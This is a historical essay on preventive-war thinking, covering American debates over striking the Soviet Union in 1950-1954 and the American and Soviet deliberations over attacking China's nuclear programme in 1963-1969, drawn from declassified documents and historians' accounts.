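The team called the day the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs "a critical date", because 100 bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country. The window would therefore close in about four years.

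According to *NSC 68*, supporters of an attack argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and held back its army only because that suited it for the moment. Some added that democracies would probably never mobilise their full strength except in a war. Nitze's team thought history gave the second argument considerable support, but said the West would have to prove it wrong.

They replied that the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow in which Western Europe would suffer terribly. They also said that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and "morally corrosive", and that many people abroad would doubt its justice, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. Even a victory would do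 little to settle the contest of ideas. They ruled out an attack unless it was demonstrably a response to a Soviet attack that was under way or imminent. In that case, they wanted the United States to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if it could. The same paragraph therefore rejected preventive war but accepted preemption.

They recommended a rapid military build-up instead. The Soviet economy was about a quarter of the size of the American one and already close to its limits, while the United States spent only 6 percent of its national product on its armed forces. The build-up would push the critical date into the future and leave time for the Soviet system to change. Without it, the team thought, the United States might withdraw into the Western Hemisphere and let the Soviet Union dominate Eurasia. Many Americans might then come to favour a surprise attack as a desperate attempt to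 reverse the balance, but the team expected the Soviet Union to strike first.

### Matthews and Anderson

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the argument soon became public. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said Americans would become "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech almost at once, saying it had not cleared the text and that the United States did not favour starting a war of any kind. Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman sent him to Ireland as ambassador.

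A week later a newspaper in Montgomery, Alabama, published an interview with Orvil Anderson, who by then headed the Air War College. Anderson said that, given the order, he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him. In a radio address the same day, 1 September, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

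According to Gentile, Vandenberg removed Anderson for publicly challenging official policy and for frightening people. Anderson had been teaching much the same doctrine at the college since 1947, so Vandenberg may have objected more to the publicity than to the idea. The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote to Anderson that the affair had put Anderson's views before the country more forcefully than anything else could have.

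### The second round, 1953–1954

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had three teams of officials argue for rival strategies that summer in an exercise called Project Solarium. One team would have drawn a line around the communist countries and treated any advance across it as the start of a general war. The most aggressive team wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through subversion, pressure and threats of force, initially at a cost of $60 billion a year. It admitted that this might increase the short-run risk of general war and that most allies would draw back in terror. But even this team rejected preventive war and an ultimatum, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *Basic National Security Policy, 1953*.

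On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. Eisenhower sent questions about it to the Atomic Energy Commission, and its new chairman, Strauss, replied on 17 September in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953). On 8 September, before that reply, Eisenhower had written a memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about what it would mean to stay permanently ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. Powell quotes this memorandum's warning about war or dictatorship, but Eisenhower went further in the next sentence. He wrote that in those circumstances Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at "the most propitious moment".

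Eisenhower was describing a future he hoped to avoid, and he did not ask anyone to prepare an attack. His reason also differed from the one in NSC 68, because he worried more about a contest that might never end than about a particular year in which the Soviet Union would catch up.

In the spring of 1954 the Advance Study Group, a small planning staff that served the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a real menace. In a note that Rosenberg found, General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded. Eisenhower also heard the group's briefing. In June he asked a gathering of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and starving. At a press conference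 in August he said he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

The Joint Chiefs as a body did not go as far as their study group had proposed, but they reasoned from the same deadline. In their memorandum of 23 June, *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc* (1954), they expected Soviet progress to cancel the American atomic advantage in the later part of fiscal years 1956 to 1959. They wanted the United States to refuse further talks until Soviet behaviour changed, and to press its demands while it still held the advantage. Using a temporary advantage to coerce an opponent also risks war if the opponent refuses.

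The disagreement came to a head on 24 November, at a meeting recorded by the National Security Council (1954). Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that a war fought before the Soviet Union had plentiful atomic weapons would end successfully for the United States, but that the Chiefs could not promise this for a later war. He expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960. Dulles asked how anyone proposed to stop the growth of the Soviet arsenal. He argued that only action against Russia itself could stop it, not pressure on China or Indochina. Radford had no answer. Eisenhower became impatient and complained that he saw no fundamental difference between the departments.

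The formal rejection came a month later in NSC 5440, a draft policy statement circulated by the National Security Council (1954). It stated that the "United States and its allies must reject the concept of preventive war", along with acts intended to provoke a war. The drafters put disputed passages in square brackets, and this sentence has none. But some would not agree to avoid provocation, and the brackets begin just after it, around a warning that Soviet leaders who thought the United States was bent on war might feel they had no choice but to start one themselves.

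When the National Security Council (1954) discussed the draft on 21 December, Dulles said preventive war was ruled out, and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said it was obviously out. Neither argued the point. Eisenhower brought it up again only to criticise Humphrey's willingness to let India go, which he said would in effect make preventive war necessary. The council adopted the rejection in January 1955 in a revised statement, NSC 5501, and a later council report repeated that such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

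### Bombing that would not have won the war

Of the five premises, the claim that an attack would succeed with bearable losses seemed weakest in 1950. The year before, a committee of two officers from each service had assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet urban areas in about thirty days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee estimated that the offensive would kill up to 2.7 million people, roughly one in ten of those living in the target cities, and injure another 4 million. It also estimated that Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity.

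They did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. Most Soviet citizens would take the bombing as proof of their government's propaganda and become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would lose mobility as fuel ran short, but when that happened would depend on stockpiles that American intelligence could not measure.

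These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target. The committee had orders to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study. If a third of the bombs had failed to arrive and the damage had fallen in proportion, the loss of industry would have been only 20 to 27 percent.

The committee considered the atomic bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage, and thought the advantages of using it early in a war would be immense. The Joint Chiefs agreed with its conclusions in general but treated those on morale as informed opinion. The committee's findings still undermine the idea that a short war would remove the Soviet threat.

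American bombers could not disarm the Soviet Union in 1949, because its means of retaliation was its army, which could occupy America's allies in Western Europe. *NSC 68* reported that if war came in 1950, the Joint Chiefs expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Bombing Soviet factories, however heavily, would not have freed the occupied countries quickly.

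Anderson's "A-bomb nests" suggest a smaller strike, on the Soviet atomic programme alone. But the CIA's estimates covered only plants that American intelligence knew of or could deduce, and Nitze's team warned that there might be others. A raid that missed one would have started the war without ending the programme.

The American stockpile had grown from roughly 300 bombs in 1950 to well over a thousand by 1954, and Radford was now willing to promise success. If doubts about winning had been the only obstacle, the argument for an attack should have become stronger. But the likely harm from a war had also grown. According to NSC 5440, the Soviet Union could now devastate major American allies and seriously damage the United States itself. A builder might face the same difficulty, because while it spends years making an attack feasible, its rival can increase the harm the builder would suffer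 by attacking.

### A danger that kept moving into the future

Almost everyone accepted that power was shifting, but they disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do with its gains. Nitze's team saw nothing in Soviet theory or practice to suggest that Soviet leaders would pass up a chance to destroy the United States in one blow. At the end of 1954, NSC 5440 said that even if the Soviet Union could cripple the United States, it would almost certainly not be tempted to start a general war unless it also believed it could escape retaliation. The paper predicted faster local expansion instead, wherever Soviet leaders thought the United States would not risk war to stop it.

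This is a much weaker version of the claim that the side that gains an advantage will exploit it, and the prospect of losing disputes in Asia was a poor reason for a nuclear war.

The predicted critical date also kept moving later. *NSC 68* concluded that the Soviet Union might be able to deliver a dangerous surprise attack within four or five years, by 1954 or 1955. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs expected the United States to lose its advantage between 1956 and 1959, and in December *NSC 5440* estimated that the Soviet Union was about five years from being able to strike a crippling blow. The American build-up explains some of the delay. Congress more than tripled military spending after the Korean War began, and the United States exploded a thermonuclear device in November 1952. An attack in 1950 would have been meant to forestall a danger predicted for 1954 that had still not arrived when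 that year ended.

The CIA's estimates for 1950 and 1954 were somewhat too high but not absurd. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who compile nuclear stockpile figures, later put the Soviet total at about five bombs in 1950 and 150 in 1954. But the top of the CIA's range for 1952 was double the bottom, and the same intelligence services had been wrong by years about the first Soviet test. The estimates therefore could not support the near-certainty that a decision for war would have needed.

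The build-up also made it much easier for officials to reject preventive war, because it gave them another remedy. The United States was rich enough to outproduce the Soviet Union and to protect its bombers well enough to keep a deterrent after its lead had gone. A country building a disarming defence might have the same choice once its rival begins to adapt, if its economy is strong, but a poorer rival facing a large defence might not.

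### The moral objection

One moral objection was that an attack would kill people for something their government had not yet done and might never do. Another was that a government must try every reasonable peaceful settlement before going to war. Nitze's team added that a free society may use force only when the need is clear to an overwhelming majority of its citizens. A surprise attack can hardly meet that condition, because asking the citizens would reveal the plan.

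Advocates could answer that waiting may kill more people than attacking. If a later war would kill 30 million people, and an early attack would prevent it but kill 2.7 million, a simple count of deaths would justify attacking once the chance of the later war passed 9 percent. This argument fails if the attack starts a great war instead of preventing one. Harmon's committee expected an attack to start one, so the moral case against attacking in 1950 rested partly on the military case.

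Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), argues that the moral objection mattered in its own right. In the early Cold War, he says, Americans widely regarded starting a war without an attack or an imminent threat as aggression, and he thinks this norm kept the preventive option from getting a full hearing under Truman and Eisenhower. The language of NSC 68 and Ridgway's reaction to the Advance Study Group support his argument. The advocates' own wording does too, since Anderson redefined an attack as defence and Forrestal called a first strike "retaliation". They would have had little reason to do this if their colleagues had been comfortable with aggression.

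The norm concerned who started the war and did very little to protect Soviet civilians once a war had begun. The same officials who rejected a surprise attack approved plans to bomb seventy cities. Crankshaft's planners even considered targeting the population, but held back because they did not understand how killing civilians would affect the enemy's will to fight.

It is hard to measure how much the norm against preventive war mattered, because there were also practical arguments against attacking. The best test would be a moment when an attack looked easy and leaders still refused on principle. The closest case is 1954, when Radford was confident of victory, but by then the Soviet Union could hit American cities and the allies would probably have deserted. That December, Dulles and Humphrey both cited the loss of allies when they argued against policies more aggressive than containment,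 but they gave no reason for rejecting preventive war. They may have found it unthinkable, or they may only have settled the question long before.

### How close the United States came

Historians disagree about how seriously to take these arguments. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), finds that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread among American officials and their advisers until late 1954. He also traces how the shifting military balance affected decisions short of war. In his account, American leaders were cautious in Korea in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt unready for a general war, and became more willing to escalate once the build-up had given them more bombs. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), describe preventive war as an idea that Americans kept raising from 1945 to 1955 and that both Truman and Eisenhower rejected.

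The two accounts are compatible if one separates the decision not to attack from the mood in which officials made it. As far as the documents show, neither president came close to ordering an attack. But a government that believes time is against it may take larger risks in a crisis, as Radford wanted, and end up in the war it has formally rejected. Trachtenberg's evidence on Korea is more useful than the other account for judging a defensive transition, because it concerns how a closing window affects ordinary policy.

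Gentile goes further than either and argues that preventive war fit comfortably with the logic of American air planning, though some of his evidence concerns preemption instead. He shows persuasively that leaders often spoke cryptically because they knew the public disliked the idea of striking first. This limits what the archives can prove. Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he would not listen to talk of preventive war, though he had raised the possibility himself in a secret memorandum eleven months before. A historian who had only the press conference would have misjudged his views, and there may have been other conversations that nobody wrote down.

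The written record has other limits. The National Security Council's minutes are staff summaries, and officials sometimes overstated a danger to win a larger budget. The documents can show which arguments people made and which policy they adopted, but not what Truman would have done if the Soviet Union had attacked Berlin in 1949, or whether an American attack would have gone as badly as Harmon's committee feared. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that preempting a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real. In this case the United States waited, so we know that the Soviet Union did not attack when it had 200 bombs, or 20,000, though nobody could have known this in 1950.

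### What the Soviet Union did while it was exposed

For four years the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, and for several more it could do little damage to the United States. It did not attack to escape this position. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin put enormous resources into building a bomb while taking care to look unafraid. Soviet engineers built jet fighters and radars to counter American bombers. The armed forces shrank to about 2.9 million after the war, then grew to more than 5 million by the middle of the 1950s, which kept Western Europe under threat. Secrecy protected Soviet plants, since American planners could not bomb those they had not found. Soviet diplomats also backed an international campaign to ban the atomic bomb.

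Stalin remained assertive despite Soviet vulnerability. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had atomic weapons, and approved the North Korean invasion in 1950. In October 1950 he used preventive-war reasoning to urge Mao Zedong to send Chinese troops to Korea. He argued that China and the Soviet Union need not fear a wider war because the United States was not yet ready for one and Japan had not recovered. "If a war is inevitable, then let it be waged now," he wrote. But he was urging China to fight while keeping the Soviet army out, and the Soviet pilots who flew over Korea used Chinese or North Korean markings.

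After Stalin died in 1953, his successors adopted a softer line towards the West. NSC 5440 described this as mainly a tactic to divide the allies, but acknowledged that fear of a general war might also be a motive.

Soviet conduct is the closest thing in this period to evidence of how a weaker state acts under threat, and it is partly reassuring. The Soviet Union found ways to make an attack dangerous for the United States without matching the American arsenal. But each year of peace also brought it more bombs, so it had strong reason to wait. A rival about to lose its deterrent to a missile defence would grow weaker each year, and waiting would help it only if it had new weapons on the way.

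## The archives: plans to strike China's nuclear programme, 1963–1969

In the 1960s China was building a nuclear force that could not yet survive an attack. Two stronger governments, the United States in 1963–64 and the Soviet Union in 1969, considered destroying it while they could. Both thought mainly of a limited preventive strike on nuclear plants and bases, which would have required much less than the war against the Soviet Union that American officers had debated in 1950.

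### Washington decides to wait

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. William Foster, who ran his arms control agency, remembered him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed such conversations as just talk. But Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, showed from newly declassified documents that officials had started contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

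Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defence, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might persuade or compel China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options in their April 1963 answer ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons plants, and they saw no guarantee that any of them would work. In December the Chiefs reported that a conventional bombing operation was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises the April study and many of the papers that followed.

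American officials repeatedly sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. Kennedy raised the matter with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in Vienna in 1961, and his envoy Averell Harriman raised it again in 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 Bundy tried Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who replied that his government already took a nuclear China for granted. In an earlier conversation Dobrynin had objected to American plans to share nuclear weapons with European allies. The Los Angeles Times reports that Moscow also still hoped to repair its alliance with Beijing.

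Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did much to weaken the case for a strike. He argued that a nuclear China would be less reckless than officials feared and would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He also warned that the United States could not be sure of eliminating China's capability and that China could rebuild. According to one policy memo, a strike would probably delay China's programme by four or five years at best. In the bargaining example with a 20-point fall in the odds, a victory that lasted only five years was not worth a war.

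The argument continued into September 1964. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, proposed a limited, non-nuclear air attack because he thought the consequences of a Chinese bomb over 15 years would be "horrendous". Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's planning staff, answered that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. He argued that China would have to worry that the United States had become more willing to use nuclear weapons against it in a local war. They disagreed about the second premise, that the side that gains power will exploit it.

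On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers tentatively ruled out an unprovoked American strike. Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. Bundy wrote that they would rather see a Chinese test than attack at that point. After the test, officials thought force was worth considering only if China first launched a major attack on a neighbour.

The test also showed that the intelligence would have been a poor basis for a raid. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. On 15 October, after another look at a supposed reactor at Baotou, the CIA predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, using enriched uranium. The Baotou plant processed nuclear fuel, and analysts had misjudged progress on the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. A raid designed to stop a plutonium bomb could easily have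 concentrated on the wrong target.

### Clashes on the Ussuri

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union had gone from allies to open enemies, and their armies faced each other along a disputed border. In 1965 the Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border, only two of them ready for combat. Four years later it had between 27 and 34, and had added mobile missiles with 500-kiloton warheads. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a study for the US Defense Department, estimates that China had more troops in the area but far fewer tanks, vehicles and aircraft.

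On 2 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. When Soviet border guards came to order a visible Chinese patrol off the island, the Chinese opened fire and killed dozens of them. On 15 March the two sides fought a second battle there, which lasted nine hours. The Soviet Union, which probably started it, fired some 10,000 artillery rounds and used a secret rocket launcher for the first time. It also kept its nuclear missile forces in the Far East on alert until 20 March.

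Mao Zedong seems to have meant the ambush as a warning. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August and claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, and he feared that China might be next. Soviet leaders instead concluded that a country willing to attack a much stronger neighbour might do anything. The weaker state did fire first in 1969, but Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little to do with that decision. China did not yet expect a strike on its nuclear force and was not trying to prevent one.

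The CIA credited China with a very small nuclear force of fewer than ten medium-range missiles, all liquid-fuelled, and a handful of bombers. In November 1968 Mao told a visitor that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power". In September 1969 four Chinese marshals, whom the leadership had asked to study the danger of war, wrote that some "adventurers" in Moscow wanted a quick war while China's nuclear weapons were still under development.

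### Threats and offers of talks

After Zhenbao, Moscow combined threats with proposals for border talks. On 21 March Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to reach Mao on a direct telephone line, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. The Soviet government sent written proposals on 29 March and 11 April. Beijing answered the second by telling Moscow to calm down and not get excited.

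The threats came through newspapers and radio. On 15 March a Soviet station broadcast in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no nuclear rockets. When Western newspapers reported such broadcasts as nuclear threats, Moscow denied making any. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Mao in April that the Soviet Union was putting on "an empty show of strength".

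Soviet pressure became harder to dismiss in the summer. Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities in June, and a former deputy commander of the Soviet missile forces took command of the Far Eastern military district. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in China's far west.

Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer with a diplomatic post at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department. Davydov asked him directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman was surprised and answered carefully. He said he could not predict exactly what his government would do, but it would be seriously concerned and would want to stay out of the conflict. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) published Stearman's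 note of the conversation for the first time.

Soviet officials asked communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy similar questions. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack, but he did not mention that Moscow had also approached Washington.

Kosygin finally got his meeting in September. He had asked for it through the Vietnamese while in Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral. Mao hesitated for so long that Kosygin had reached Soviet Central Asia on his way home before he turned back to Beijing.

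Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou said that Moscow must know how limited China's nuclear weapons were, and that the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents at home, was keeping China busy. But he warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. Kosygin said his country had no interest in a war. The two governments later agreed to open border talks on 20 October, and China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts concluded that China had "flinched".

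### A plan or a bluff?

Historians disagree about whether Moscow seriously considered a strike or only wanted to frighten China into talking. Gerson favours the second view. He thinks military planners probably studied a nuclear strike as one option among many, but he finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated launching one. He sees some signs that they may have considered a conventional air strike more seriously. The available Soviet records are too incomplete to settle the matter.

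American intelligence agencies thought a strike was possible but not likely. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* (1969) of 12 August, which the State Department later published, they saw "some chance" that Moscow might believe it could hit China's nuclear and missile sites without starting a long war. They also thought China's growing arsenal was an argument for the Soviet Union to attack soon rather than several years later. They finished the estimate six days before Davydov's lunch, so his question did not influence it. But they inferred Soviet leaders' possible aims from the military balance and recent troop movements, and had no record of a Soviet decision.

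The military activity was unusual. The CIA's *The Soviet Buildup Against China* describes how a bomber regiment that normally trained for war in Europe flew to the Far East for exercises. In late August, American intelligence also detected a stand-down of the Soviet air force there, which can precede an attack because it allows crews to prepare their aircraft. The Soviet government would have taken such steps whether it was planning a strike or only wanted its threats to look real. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later called the stand-down a brutal warning "at a minimum".

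American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov's question. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon on 10 September that Davydov was very unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were discussing, and put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Kissinger thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", but added that this did not mean they intended to attack. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China, testing reactions to a real plan, or both.

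The question would have been weak evidence even if Davydov had asked it on orders. Suppose an American analyst thought there was a 20 percent chance of a real plan, and that Moscow would ask such a question 60 percent of the time if it had one and 50 percent of the time if it was bluffing. Hearing the question should raise the estimate only to 23 percent.

Nixon also received a less direct warning on 22 August, when Kissinger (1969) told him in *Morning Briefing Items* that Australian communist leaders had concluded that the Soviet Union intended a large-scale attack on China. Kissinger doubted that they had inside information, but found it interesting that such longtime observers of Moscow were alarmed. Moscow had been asking the Australians about an attack, so their alarm may show only that the Soviet messages frightened them.

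Other Soviet officials made blunt remarks that don't amount to a plan. In April Kosygin's son-in-law and a colleague said in Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. General Sergei Krakhmalov, the military attaché in Tehran, said in September that Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces. He was threatening retaliation, which is little evidence about a preventive strike.

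Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, claimed in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that after the March ambush the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, advocated the "unrestricted use" of multi-megaton weapons to remove the Chinese threat permanently. In Shevchenko's account, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, answered that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would not defeat a country of China's size.

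This account may be unreliable, because Shevchenko worked at the United Nations in 1969 and was probably repeating what others had told him. His memoir also presents him as less hawkish than he sounded in September 1969, when he told an American diplomat that China was wrong to think Moscow would not use "larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons". Gerson refers to other evidence of Grechko's views, so the minister may well have been an extremist on China, but his opinion was not a government decision.

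Soviet behaviour fits a campaign of pressure better than preparation for a surprise attack. Moscow made its threats in places where China would hear them and kept asking for talks. A government planning a surprise would have had good reason to stay quiet. The American embassy in Moscow also noticed that Soviet leaders were doing little to prepare their public for a war.

Kosygin's journey supports the same conclusion. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger passed on a CIA analysis of possible reasons for it. The CIA doubted that Kosygin had come to deliver an ultimatum, because Moscow could have done that through China's representative there instead of sending its premier on a humiliating detour. It thought he was more likely looking for a way to reduce the danger while warning that the Soviet Union would respond strongly to further trouble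 on the border. In 1971 American intelligence agencies still judged that the main aim of the Soviet hints had been to get China to negotiate.

The threats continued for a while. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of any attack only afterwards. By then China had agreed to one meeting but not yet to formal talks, so Moscow still had a reason to keep up the pressure.

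The evidence therefore suggests that the Soviet Union made the threat to force talks and had real military options to back it up. But such a threat can become a plan if the other side refuses to give way. If China had staged another ambush that autumn, Soviet leaders might have felt they had to act or lose credibility.

### Did Washington threaten to retaliate?

In 2010 the Chinese historian Liu Chenshan claimed that American threats had stopped a Soviet nuclear attack on China. According to The Telegraph's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*, he wrote that Soviet diplomats had asked the United States to stay neutral. In his account, Washington answered that it would fire nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked China, and Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had already signed the order.

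Gerson finds no support for this in the available American archives, and the documents from 1969 make it implausible. Kissinger said that supporting China outright would be practically a declaration of war on the Soviet Union. Officials worried that even strong diplomatic support would badly damage relations with Moscow for years, and Nixon hoped for talks on limiting nuclear arms. They chose neutrality, although Kissinger wanted to lean towards China through steps such as trade. One of his staff wrote that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States, and might even solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons.

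American contingency planners recommended raising the alert level of US forces if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons. This would have been a precaution taken after an attack, much weaker than a promise to bomb Soviet cities.

Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert in October 1969. It ran from the 13th to the 30th, and towards the end bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew airborne patrols. The orders to commanders did not state the alert's purpose, which historians have since disputed. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that Nixon wanted to frighten Soviet leaders into helping him end the Vietnam War. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball reach the same conclusion in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015). The rival explanation is that Nixon was warning Moscow not to attack China.

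The timing makes the Vietnam explanation more convincing. The crisis between Moscow and Beijing had been at its worst in August and early September, and by 13 October the two governments had agreed to meet on 20 October. When Nixon saw Dobrynin that day, he pressed him about Vietnam. The rival explanation must also explain why Nixon would rely on an unexplained alert when his government had not yet told Moscow plainly that it opposed a strike on China.

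### What seems to have held Moscow back

Three dangers weighed against a Soviet strike, and all of them concern the third premise, that an attack would succeed with losses the attacker could bear.

One argument against a Soviet attack was that some Chinese weapons might survive. If China had ten missiles and the attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only 35 percent. The attackers would need a 99 percent chance against each missile to be 90 percent sure of destroying all ten. China could also rebuild, as American planners had recognised in 1964. The argument that weapons might survive appears mostly in American assessments, however. Most Soviet military specialists apparently believed that China's force could not survive a first strike and retaliate.

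A long conventional war probably worried Soviet leaders more. China threatened to answer a strike with a "people's war", a drawn-out struggle on the ground in which its huge population would wear the invader down. Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and parts of the Trans-Siberian Railway lay close to the border. Shevchenko described Soviet leaders as terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. He has some support on this point, since other Soviet officials thought that only nuclear weapons could stop a mass attack, and some wanted to lay nuclear mines along the border.

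China's army therefore protected China as the Soviet army had protected the Soviet Union in 1950. A strike on nuclear bases could not eliminate the army, so the Soviet Union could disarm China's missile force and still face a ruinous war. A rival that relies on its missiles to deter a distant state building a disarming defence would lack this protection.

The American reaction did less to restrain Soviet leaders. Stearman's reply to Davydov contained no threat, and Kissinger feared that Moscow might take American silence as acceptance. On 29 September he asked Nixon to let the State Department prepare guidance "deploring" reports of a Soviet plan to strike. Nixon initialled the request, but it is unclear whether the State Department received it. Soviet leaders may still have worried that an attack would bring China and the United States closer. Zhou had warned Kosygin that even a technically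 successful strike would cause "colossal political problems" for decades.

The fourth premise, that no peaceful remedy would work, failed in September. China agreed to talk, and the border fighting that had started the crisis died down. The agreement was to discuss river islands, and the talks did nothing to limit China's arsenal, so they would have been a poor substitute for a strike if Moscow had been determined to prevent a nuclear China. Soviet leaders accepted them anyway, which suggests that they cared more about the border than about losing their chance to strike, or that they thought the chance was not worth a war.

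The other premises were stronger from Moscow's point of view. China's arsenal was bound to grow. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, publicly recalled Mao's casual remarks about losing half of mankind in a nuclear war, and the ambush at Zhenbao seemed to confirm that Mao was reckless. Soviet leaders could thus expect a hostile neighbour to become much more dangerous soon and still decide not to attack it. Unlike a state building a disarming defence, they had no defence that would reduce the consequences of attacking China.

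### What China did while it expected an attack

By late August Chinese leaders had begun to take the Soviet threats seriously. On the 27th they set up a group under Zhou to prepare to evacuate cities and move important industries, and told city residents to dig shelters and store supplies. The next day they mobilised the border provinces and ordered rival political factions to stop fighting and hand in their weapons.

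Gerson attributes these orders mainly to Helms's remarks about Soviet soundings, which made the threats more believable, but the dates do not fit well. American newspapers reported the remarks on 28 August, when it was already evening in Beijing, so China had probably issued at least the first order before its leaders could read the reports. The ambush in Xinjiang two weeks earlier, or word from foreign communists about the Soviet approaches, may have mattered more.

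Chinese leaders remained alarmed after Kosygin's visit on 11 September. Before he landed, they had feared that his plane would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviet Union had used in Czechoslovakia. Afterwards they noticed that he had never firmly ruled out a nuclear strike and that no senior officials had met him when he got home. Mao and his designated successor, the defence minister Lin Biao, decided that the visit had been a smokescreen, like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

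China also tested two nuclear devices that month. The first, which the State Department dates to 22 September, was its first underground test, and the second was thermonuclear. Some scholars interpret the tests as a warning to Moscow. But China had publicised earlier tests widely and did not announce these until early October. Gerson suspects that its leaders wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union.

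Lin expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. He dispersed aircraft from airports around Beijing, had obstacles put on the runways and armed the airport staff. He also proposed draining a large reservoir so that Soviet bombs could not burst its dam, but Zhou stopped him because the water would have flooded dozens of communities. When no attack came, the leaders became surer that one was on its way, and now expected it when the Soviet negotiators arrived.

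On 14 October the party's central committee advised leaders to leave Beijing before the talks began. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while senior officers moved into a command centre under a mountain west of the capital. On 18 October Lin ordered the army to disperse its tanks, aircraft and artillery and told the missile forces to prepare for launch. This is the only time China is known to have put its nuclear weapons on full alert. The Soviet plane landed without incident, and the talks opened on 20 October.

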